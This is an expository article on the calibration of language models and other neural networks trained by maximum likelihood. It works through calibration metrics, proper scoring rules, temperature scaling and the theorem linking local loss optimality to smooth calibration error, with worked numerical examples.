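# Are language models trained by maximum likelihood calibrated? The cross-entropy result, the measurements, and the problem of abstention

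## What calibration is and how it is measured

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Statisticians and meteorologists developed the idea for weather forecasts, and researchers now apply it to language models. These models write true and false statements in the same fluent prose. Reliable probabilities would help readers decide which answers to check, and would let developers set a rule for when a model should say "I don't know" instead of guessing. There is some theoretical reason to hope for such probabilities, because developers initially train the models by scoring the probabilities they give to text.

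### Language models as probability distributions

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives a probability for the whole of it. For a prompt $x$ and a response made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$,

$$P(\text{response} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

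The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the response so far. If the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of an answer and "Jefferson" a probability of 0.9 as the next, the two-token answer has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. To produce text, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text.

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of text. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may respond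 to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as an exam paper would. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied base models at the AI company Anthropic. These had up to 52 billion parameters and were pretrained on 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of them computer code.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good replies), training on people's preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well. The argument from cross-entropy applies most directly to base models, but the public mostly uses post-trained ones.

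### From rainy days to right answers

The standard definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when he puts the chance of rain at 30%, and if the same holds for the other probabilities he uses. Checking this requires a tally of forecasts and outcomes, but not the "true" chance of rain on any single day.

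Calibration is useful for making decisions, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) show with an example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, even if the forecast is cruder than the true chance. If the forecast is miscalibrated, that threshold may be wrong.

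For a question-answering model the event is "this answer is correct", and the forecast is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the answer it ranks first. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the requirement as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. This is confidence calibration. It ignores whatever probability the model spreads over the answers it ranks lower. Calibration of the full distribution is stricter: among all the cases where the model reports a given set of probabilities over the possible answers, each answer must be right as often as its own probability implies. Take a model that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three options every time. If the options turn out right in 60%, 10% and 30% of cases, the model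 has perfect confidence calibration, and its probabilities for the other two options are still badly off. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adopts the confidence version as slightly weaker but more practical, and most of the measurements on language models do likewise.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.6, and six are right.

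The commonest summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here the gap is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

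The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 0.9 confidence, the seven right answers contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 2.50. At 0.6, the six right answers contribute 0.16 each and the four wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 2.40. The sum, 4.90, divided by twenty answers gives a score of 0.245. Lower is better, and always giving a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

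A reliability diagram plots the same tally, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In the example, one point is on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and the other is below it, at (0.9, 0.7), which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few. With ten answers, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.9 each time will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

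### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

The model in the example got thirteen of twenty answers right, an accuracy of 65%, regardless of the confidences it attached to them. Discrimination, which is separate from both accuracy and calibration, is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5.

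Keeping the same twenty answers and changing only the confidences pulls the measures apart. The ECE figures here group answers by their exact confidence.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 in place of every 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 if right, 0.49 if wrong | 0.49 | 0.240 | 1.00 |

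The third row is a forecaster who always states the average rate. Dawid gives the example of someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day and is well calibrated. Because the stated confidence never varies, it can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The confidences in the last row separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are poorly calibrated. Anyone who took 0.51 at face value would think an answer that is certain to be right had only about an even chance of being right.

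The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to rank answers. A constant confidence of 0.65 scores better than the original confidences because the original model's overconfidence raises its Brier score by 0.02, while its slight ability to rank the answers lowers it by only 0.0025 (lower is better). When better information is available, reporting the average accuracy for every answer does not minimize the expected Brier score, though it can minimize ECE.

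Developers rarely publish these calibration measures alongside accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call the review an illustration rather than a survey.

### The trouble with bins

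ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. The last row of the table has an ECE of 0.49 with ten bins of equal width, because 0.49 and 0.51 fall on either side of a boundary. With five bins, they share a bin and the ECE drops to about 0.15.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give an extreme example of this with two cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that assigns ½ to both is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions shift by a tiny $\varepsilon$, to ½ − $\varepsilon$ and ½ + $\varepsilon$, the exact ECE rises from 0 to almost ½. With equal-width bins, the result is 0 for an odd number of bins and about ½ for an even number. The exact ECE, which uses no bins, can't in general be estimated from a finite sample, because a model may never give the same confidence twice, which leaves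 only one outcome to average at each confidence value.

Smooth calibration error was designed to remove the jump. Write $p$ for the prediction and $y$ for the outcome (0 or 1). Both measures look for a weighting function $w$, with values between −1 and 1, that makes the average of $w(p)(y - p)$ as large as possible. For exact ECE any such function will do, including one that flips from −1 to 1 right at ½, which is how it catches the two-case predictor. Smooth calibration error admits only functions whose value changes by no more than the prediction does:

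$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\ \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(p)\,(y - p)\,]\,\bigr|, \qquad |w(u) - w(v)| \le |u - v|.$$

This measure is roughly $\varepsilon/2$ in both cases, so a tiny change in the predictions makes a tiny change in the error. It is used mainly in proofs about trained models.

The defect's effect on practical measurement is less clear. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared versions of one image classifier and found that the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of 5. They also identified a bias in favour of vague forecasts. If a predictor reports many distinct and true probabilities, few cases fall in each bin, and the resulting noise counts as error. There is less noise when a predictor always gives the same forecast, because all its cases fall in one bin.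 However, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, built a continuous version of ECE and found, in initial experiments on pretrained image classifiers, that binned ECE tracked it closely. Two thousand bins is an extreme choice, and binning probably doesn't explain a large difference in ECE between two language models, though it might explain a difference of a point or two.

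### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration is relative to a distribution of cases, so a model that is calibrated on one set of questions may be miscalibrated on another, or on a subset of the first. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of four answers whose real chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These chances average 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated over the four together. But it is overconfident for a user who asks only the first two questions, where its accuracy is 65%, and underconfident for one who asks only the last two, where its accuracy is 95%.

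Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can disagree. One may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because each forecaster's record averages over a different group of days. The choice of group matters particularly for base models, because pretraining fits a model to the next tokens of its training text, and good calibration on that text does not guarantee good calibration on a set of medical exam questions.

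### Four ways of reading a probability off a language model

Unlike a weather forecaster, who states the probability of an event directly, a language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens. The evaluator has to convert these into a probability that an answer is correct. Researchers do this in four main ways.

One method is to list the possible answers in the prompt, label them (A), (B), (C), and read off the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options first. Otherwise its probability splits among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For an answer in the model's own words, some researchers instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.67 for the "Thomas Jefferson" above). This keeps long answers from scoring low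 merely because they are long, but the result still applies to only one wording.

Sampling avoids the wording problem. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times and uses the share of samples that give a particular answer as the model's confidence in it. If 21 of 30 answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. Someone still has to decide which answers are equivalent, and the share is misleading when a question has many right answers. One example, which Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, is a request to name a composite (non-prime) integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, but each number would appear in only about 1% of the samples.

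The evaluator can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability the model assigns to (A). Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). The proposed answer is often one the model produced earlier, although a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's.

An evaluator can also ask the model for its best guess and a probability, such as 0.8, that the guess is correct. Because the model generates this stated confidence as text, it may differ from the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

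A model may be calibrated in one of these readings and not in another, and even a single reading changes with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open post-trained models on four sets of questions, for twenty settings in all. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The same answers appeared underconfident in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 settings, changing the prompt reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence was better calibrated. The change of prompt moved the gap in ECE between the two by 0.287 on average,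 while changing how ECE was estimated moved it by at most 0.027. The effect of the prompt was weaker in the base versions of the five models.

No single way of measuring a model's confidence is clearly best. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among samples had the best Brier scores but took about ten times as much computation, and that stated confidence depended on the format of the request. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared sample agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. The comparison used only fifty questions, so these differences were well within the margin of error.

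Which kind of confidence to measure depends partly on who will use it. Chatbot users see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so a model can convey its confidence to them only in words. The mathematical results about maximum likelihood concern token probabilities, which these users don't see.

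## The cross-entropy result and its limits

A training text shows which token came next, but not how probable it was. Even so, expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. This is the main theoretical reason to expect calibration from maximum likelihood, but the proof applies to a model at the exact minimum, which no real model reaches.

### The minimum of log loss

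Take a single prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the true probability that token $y$ comes next, meaning the share of cases in which $y$ would follow in an endless supply of text of the same kind. Let $q(y)$ be the model's probability. Adding and subtracting the same sum splits the expected log loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

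The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the true distribution. It is the loss of a forecaster who knows $p$ exactly, and changing the model does not affect it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, the extra loss from reporting $q$ instead of $p$.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = q(y)/p(y)$ and summing over the tokens that can occur gives

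$$-\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{p(y)>0} p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_{p(y)>0} \bigl(q(y) - p(y)\bigr) \;\le\; 0.$$

Equality requires $q(y) = p(y)$ for every token that can occur, which leaves no probability for the others. The true distribution is therefore the only one that minimizes cross-entropy. A model that reaches this minimum is calibrated, because whenever it gives a token a probability of 0.3, the token's true probability is also 0.3, and it comes next in 30% of such cases.

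Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first has a true probability of 0.6. A model that assigns it 0.7 has an expected loss of −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that assigns it 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.673, which is the entropy. The difference, 0.023, is the divergence. Assigning 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.693, slightly less than assigning 0.7, and assigning 0.99 gives 1.85.

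Some reasonable-looking losses are minimized by a forecast other than the true probability. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the expected penalty in this example would be 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. That is lowest at q = 1, so training on it would push the model towards certainty about something that happens 60% of the time.

### Proper scoring rules

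A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other report does. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general characterisation of proper losses for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, and Savage used them as a foundation for subjective probability in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, technical report 2005, journal article 2007) extended the characterisation to general sets of outcomes.

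They write scores as rewards, so the signs are reversed here. Each strictly proper loss corresponds to a strictly concave entropy function. With two outcomes, the entropy is a curve over the true probability $p$. The expected loss from reporting $q$ is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve at $q$. A tangent to a strictly concave curve lies above it everywhere except at the point of contact, so only reporting $p$ minimizes the expected loss. In the example, the tangent at 0.7 has a height of 0.696 at 0.6, where the curve has a height of 0.673.

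The Brier score comes from the curve $p(1-p)$ in the same way. Its expected excess over the minimum is $(q - p)^2$, or 0.01 for the model that predicts 0.7.

### From tokens to whole texts

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. The divergence adds up in the same way. Write $P$ for the true distribution over responses to a prompt $x$, $Q$ for the model's, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Then

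$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

No term is negative, so the total is zero only if the model's next-token distribution matches the true one after every opening that can occur. Its probabilities for whole responses are then correct too, and so is the combined probability of all responses that share a meaning. If such a model gives "Thomas Jefferson" a probability of 0.45, as in the earlier example, 45% of real continuations begin that way.

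The average in the formula is over openings drawn from real text. An opening that never occurs in real text adds nothing to the loss, so the result doesn't constrain what the model does after it. This matters when a model continues its own output, which may drift away from anything in the training data. Small errors also accumulate. An average divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens, so the model typically gives the text about a seventh of its true probability.

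The true distribution here is over text. Suppose 80% of the writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". The loss-minimising model assigns these continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which are calibrated forecasts of what people write. They are also calibrated as confidence in the facts only if answers that 80% of writers give are right about 80% of the time, which the proof does not establish.

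### Calibration and refinement

A model that falls short of the minimum can have poorly calibrated probabilities, or probabilities that don't distinguish one case from another. Let $Q$ now stand for the forecast in a particular case, $Y$ for the outcome, and $r_Q$ for the observed distribution of outcomes among all the cases with that same forecast. For a weather forecaster, it is the share of rainy days among those with a 30% forecast. Repeating the earlier step with $r_Q$ in place of $p$ gives

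$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(r_Q\,\|\,Q)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(r_Q)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies of the outcomes they predict, and it is zero for a calibrated model. The refinement term is the uncertainty that would remain if every forecast were replaced with its observed frequency. It is low when the forecasts sort cases into groups with nearly certain outcomes. Other strictly proper losses split the same way, each with its own entropy and divergence functions, which Gneiting and Raftery define.

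The table applies the split to the twenty answers from the previous section, with figures in nats.

| Confidence attached to the answers | Log loss | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (7 of 10 right) and 0.6 (6 of 10 right) | 0.719 | 0.077 | 0.642 |
| 0.7 in place of every 0.9 | 0.642 | 0 | 0.642 |
| 0.65 for everything | 0.647 | 0 | 0.647 |
| 0.51 if right, 0.49 if wrong | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |

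In the last row the entire loss is miscalibration, and changing 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0 would remove it.

Training minimises the sum of the calibration and refinement terms, so a lower loss may come with worse calibration. For example, a change that adds 0.05 to the calibration term and takes 0.10 off the refinement term lowers the loss by 0.05. This conflict disappears when the model matches the true distribution, because both terms are then as low as they can be.

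### Short of the minimum

If the family of models contains the true distribution, minimising the expected loss finds it. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call this case "not particularly insightful" because they don't expect it to hold for the families people use in practice. A network of a given size can compute only some functions, and training may not find its best parameters.

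Training data are also finite. Developers minimise the average loss over a sample, so the proof applies with the sample's frequencies in place of $p$. Most long passages occur only once in a training set, so the token that follows one has a sample frequency of 1. A model flexible enough to fit every example would give that token a probability close to 1, even if its true probability were 0.6. Gneiting and Raftery note that estimates from a strictly proper score, including maximum likelihood estimates, approach the true parameter as the sample grows. This result assumes that the model family contains the true distribution.

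More data would not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues give an example with unlimited data in which minimising log loss produces a badly calibrated model. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a number $x$ into a probability with two adjustable parameters, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

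$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax+b)}}.$$

Half the cases have outcome 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The outcome is always 0 below −1 and always 1 above 1. Between −1 and 1, where half of all cases fall, both outcomes are equally likely. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore a step function with values 0, ½ and 1, which a logistic curve can't match.

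The member of the family with $a = b = 0$ is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns every case a probability of 0.5 and half of all outcomes are 1. Its expected log loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, which is not the minimum. The best intercept is 0 by symmetry, and solving numerically for the best slope gives about 1.45, with a loss of about 0.424.

The resulting curve is wrong almost everywhere. At $x = 0.9$ it gives 0.79, where the outcome is 1 only half the time. At $x = 1.1$ it gives 0.83, where the outcome is always 1. The average gap between prediction and frequency is about 0.12. The refinement term has fallen from 0.693 to 0.347, the lowest possible value, because the curve gives every $x$ its own forecast and so loses no information about $x$. The calibration term has risen from zero to nearly 0.08. Minimising the loss still leads to this curve because the refinement term falls by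 much more than the calibration term rises.

The belief that log loss guarantees calibration is common. Błasiok and colleagues found it in the user guide to scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, which gave it as the reason logistic regression is well calibrated by default. The two-parameter example refutes the general claim, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, because a large network can fit a staircase much more closely than a model with two parameters can.

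### Image classifiers

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks generally well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. But when they tested the more accurate networks of 2017, also trained with cross-entropy, they found widespread overconfidence. They trained image and document classifiers on standard datasets and measured the ECE with 15 bins. On most of the datasets it was between 4% and 10%.

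They also tried temperature scaling, a form of post-processing that divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. They chose the temperature that minimised log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

| Data | Network | ECE as trained | ECE after temperature scaling |
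|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| 20 News (news articles, 20 categories) | Deep averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, a much shallower design from the 1990s, but its ECE was over three times as high. In further experiments on the same images, making a ResNet deeper or wider increased the ECE, though Guo and colleagues don't claim that size was the cause. They also followed one 110-layer network through training. Late in the run, its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

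Temperature scaling is reversible, so it can't change the refinement term, and any reduction in log loss must come from the calibration term. Fitting a single parameter, the temperature, removed most of the ResNet's measured calibration error on CIFAR-100, which means the original training had left room for an easy improvement.

Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* examined 180 image classifiers from 16 families, using 40,000 ImageNet photographs for its main test. It found that the newest designs were both accurate and well calibrated without any rescaling. Two sizes of Vision Transformer, an image model built on an architecture first designed for language, had ECEs of 1.0% and 1.7%, with error rates of 19.4% and 11.8%. The study used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, while the 2017 study used 15 bins of equal width. More bins tend to inflate the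 estimate, so this difference probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Part of the older pattern remained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the larger models in most families were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, as with the two Vision Transformers. On heavily corrupted images, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. For one ResNet design, going from 1.3 million pretraining images to 300 million did not change the ECE after temperature scaling, which stayed at 1.85%. Longer pretraining of a larger ResNet cut its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

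Proper losses were standard throughout, so the choice of loss can't by itself explain why calibration got worse and then better. Błasiok and colleagues propose that calibration depends on local loss optimality, which means that no simple adjustment to the trained model's outputs would lower its loss on new data.

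## Calibration without a perfect model: the local optimality result

Local loss optimality is a much weaker condition than reaching the minimum of the loss, and a model can satisfy it while being far from the true distribution. In 2023 Błasiok and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this condition is equivalent to calibration. They explain why trained networks would satisfy it partly by proof and partly by conjecture.

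### The exact version

Let $p$ be the model's prediction in a particular case, $y$ the outcome (0 or 1) and $\ell$ any strictly proper loss. A post-processing rule $\kappa$ takes a prediction and returns another one. The model is perfectly calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, p)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(p))] \quad \text{for every rule } \kappa.$$

Suppose first that the model is calibrated, and take all the cases where it predicts 0.7. The outcome is 1 in 70% of them. A rule depends only on the prediction, so it must give all these cases the same new number. Because the loss is proper, no number has a lower expected loss here than 0.7. The same holds for every other prediction the model makes, so no rule can lower the average loss.

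Now suppose the model is miscalibrated, and the outcome is 1 in only 60% of the cases where it predicts 0.7. Let $\kappa$ replace each prediction with the frequency observed among the cases that received it, so that 0.7 becomes 0.6. Because the loss is strictly proper, this lowers the expected loss wherever the prediction and the frequency differ. So at least one rule improves the model, which completes the proof.

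No post-processing rule can reduce the loss by more than the calibration term from the previous section. A rule can worsen the refinement term by merging groups of cases, but it can't improve that term because it can't split them. Local loss optimality therefore doesn't imply that a model is informative. For example, a forecaster who gives the average rate of rain every day satisfies the condition.

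Local loss optimality is defined by comparing a model with post-processed versions of itself. This differs from the usual local minimum in optimisation, where small changes to the parameters don't lower the loss, because some post-processed versions may need quite different parameters or lie outside the model's family. A post-processed decision tree always stays in the family. The tree sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf a number, so post-processing only changes those numbers and produces another tree of the same shape. The tree with the lowest expected loss for its size is therefore calibrated, even if it is a crude predictor.

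### Allowing for small errors

Neural networks are harder to deal with because some rules have jumps that a network can't easily compute. Consider again two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1, and a model that predicts 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second. A rule that jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ would lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0. It seems unreasonable to fault a network for missing such a correction, and nobody expects a network to be perfectly calibrated.

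Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth corrections. A rule has the form $\kappa(p) = p + \eta(p)$, where the correction $\eta$ changes by no more than the prediction does: $|\eta(u) - \eta(v)| \le |u - v|$. The post-processing gap is the most that such a rule can take off the expected squared loss:

$$\text{pGap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2\bigr] - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\kappa(p))^2\bigr].$$

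Their theorem ties this gap to smooth calibration error, the measure introduced earlier to avoid the sudden jumps of ECE:

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

The proof is short. Expanding the square shows that a correction $\eta$ reduces the expected loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(p)(y-p)] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(p)^2].$$

The correction $\eta$ is one of the weighting functions allowed in smooth calibration error, so the first term is at most 2 smCE. The second term can only reduce the total, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, we use as the correction the weighting function that attains the smooth calibration error, multiplied by that error. The first term is then 2 smCE² and the second subtracts at most smCE², so the loss falls by at least smCE². If the correction pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest endpoint does not increase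 the loss.

In the twenty-answer example, the smooth calibration error is 0.1. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 is a smooth enough correction, and it lowers the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225, so the gap is 0.02. For a smooth calibration error of 0.1, the theorem allows a gap anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2.

Błasiok and colleagues also show that neither bound can be tightened in general. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which equals the lower bound. The model that predicts 0.49 and 0.51 has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049 and a gap of 0.0097, which is close to the upper bound.

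Because the lower bound squares the calibration error, guaranteeing a small error requires a much smaller gap. A gap of 0.01 allows a smooth calibration error of up to 0.1, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a gap below 0.0001. A developer who fits a recalibration rule on held-out data and sees little improvement has some evidence of good calibration, but only for the rules they tried, and only if the improvement is numerically very small.

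The theorem also doesn't concern ECE directly. According to *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025), smooth calibration error bounds the binned ECE from above and below, so a result about one gives some information about the other.

### Cross-entropy and logits

Language models are trained on cross-entropy, but the theorem fails if cross-entropy simply replaces the squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues show this with two equally common cases, in which outcome 1 has probability 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. A model predicts $\varepsilon$ for the first and $1-\varepsilon$ for the second. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the cross-entropy grows without limit because one time in ten the model gives the outcome that occurs a probability of only $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the loss is 1.38 nats, and a smooth rule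 that moves the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers it to 0.33.

The difficulty comes from the steepness of the log loss near 0 and 1. For proper losses without such steep regions, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that smooth calibration error tightly characterises how much smooth post-processing can reduce the loss.

For cross-entropy, the solution is to correct the logit instead of the probability. The logit of a prediction $p$ is $t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for a prediction of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. A network usually computes the logit and converts it to a probability in its last step, so extra layers would naturally go before that step and act on logits. The permitted rules are $t \mapsto t + \eta(t)$, where $\eta$ changes by no more than $t$ does and never moves a logit by more than 4. Dividing every logit by 2, which is temperature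 scaling at a temperature of 2, is one such rule as long as the logits lie between −8 and 8.

The calibration measure changes to match. Its weighting functions now depend on the logit, stay between −1 and 1, and change by at most a quarter of the change in the logit. With stars marking the logit versions of both quantities,

$$2\,(\text{smCE}^*)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}^* \;\le\; 4\,\text{smCE}^*, \qquad \text{smCE} \le \text{smCE}^*.$$

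In the troublesome example, the limit of 4 keeps the gap finite. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the logits are about −13.8 and 13.8, and moving each one 4 units towards zero reduces the loss by about 0.4 nats. The logit version of the calibration error is 0.1, so the gap is at its upper bound.

Together, the two inequalities imply that ordinary smooth calibration error is at most the square root of half the gap. The table shows the largest error possible for a given gap under each loss.

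| Post-processing gap | Largest smCE, squared loss | Largest smCE, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The gaps in the last column are in nats and refer to logit rules, so the columns aren't a comparison of the two losses. Under either loss, halving the permitted calibration error requires reducing the gap to a quarter of its size.

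### Why a large network might meet the condition

The theorem applies to any predictor, however it was produced, so it doesn't explain why training would leave only a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues offer several reasons, some stronger than others.

The most intuitive argument concerns depth. A few extra layers can compute a smooth correction to a single number. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss on new data, developers could add those layers, retrain and get a better model. Developers who compete on loss have presumably done this already, so a state-of-the-art network should have little left to gain from such a correction. This is an informal argument about how developers behave, and it assumes that they can train the added layers nearly perfectly.

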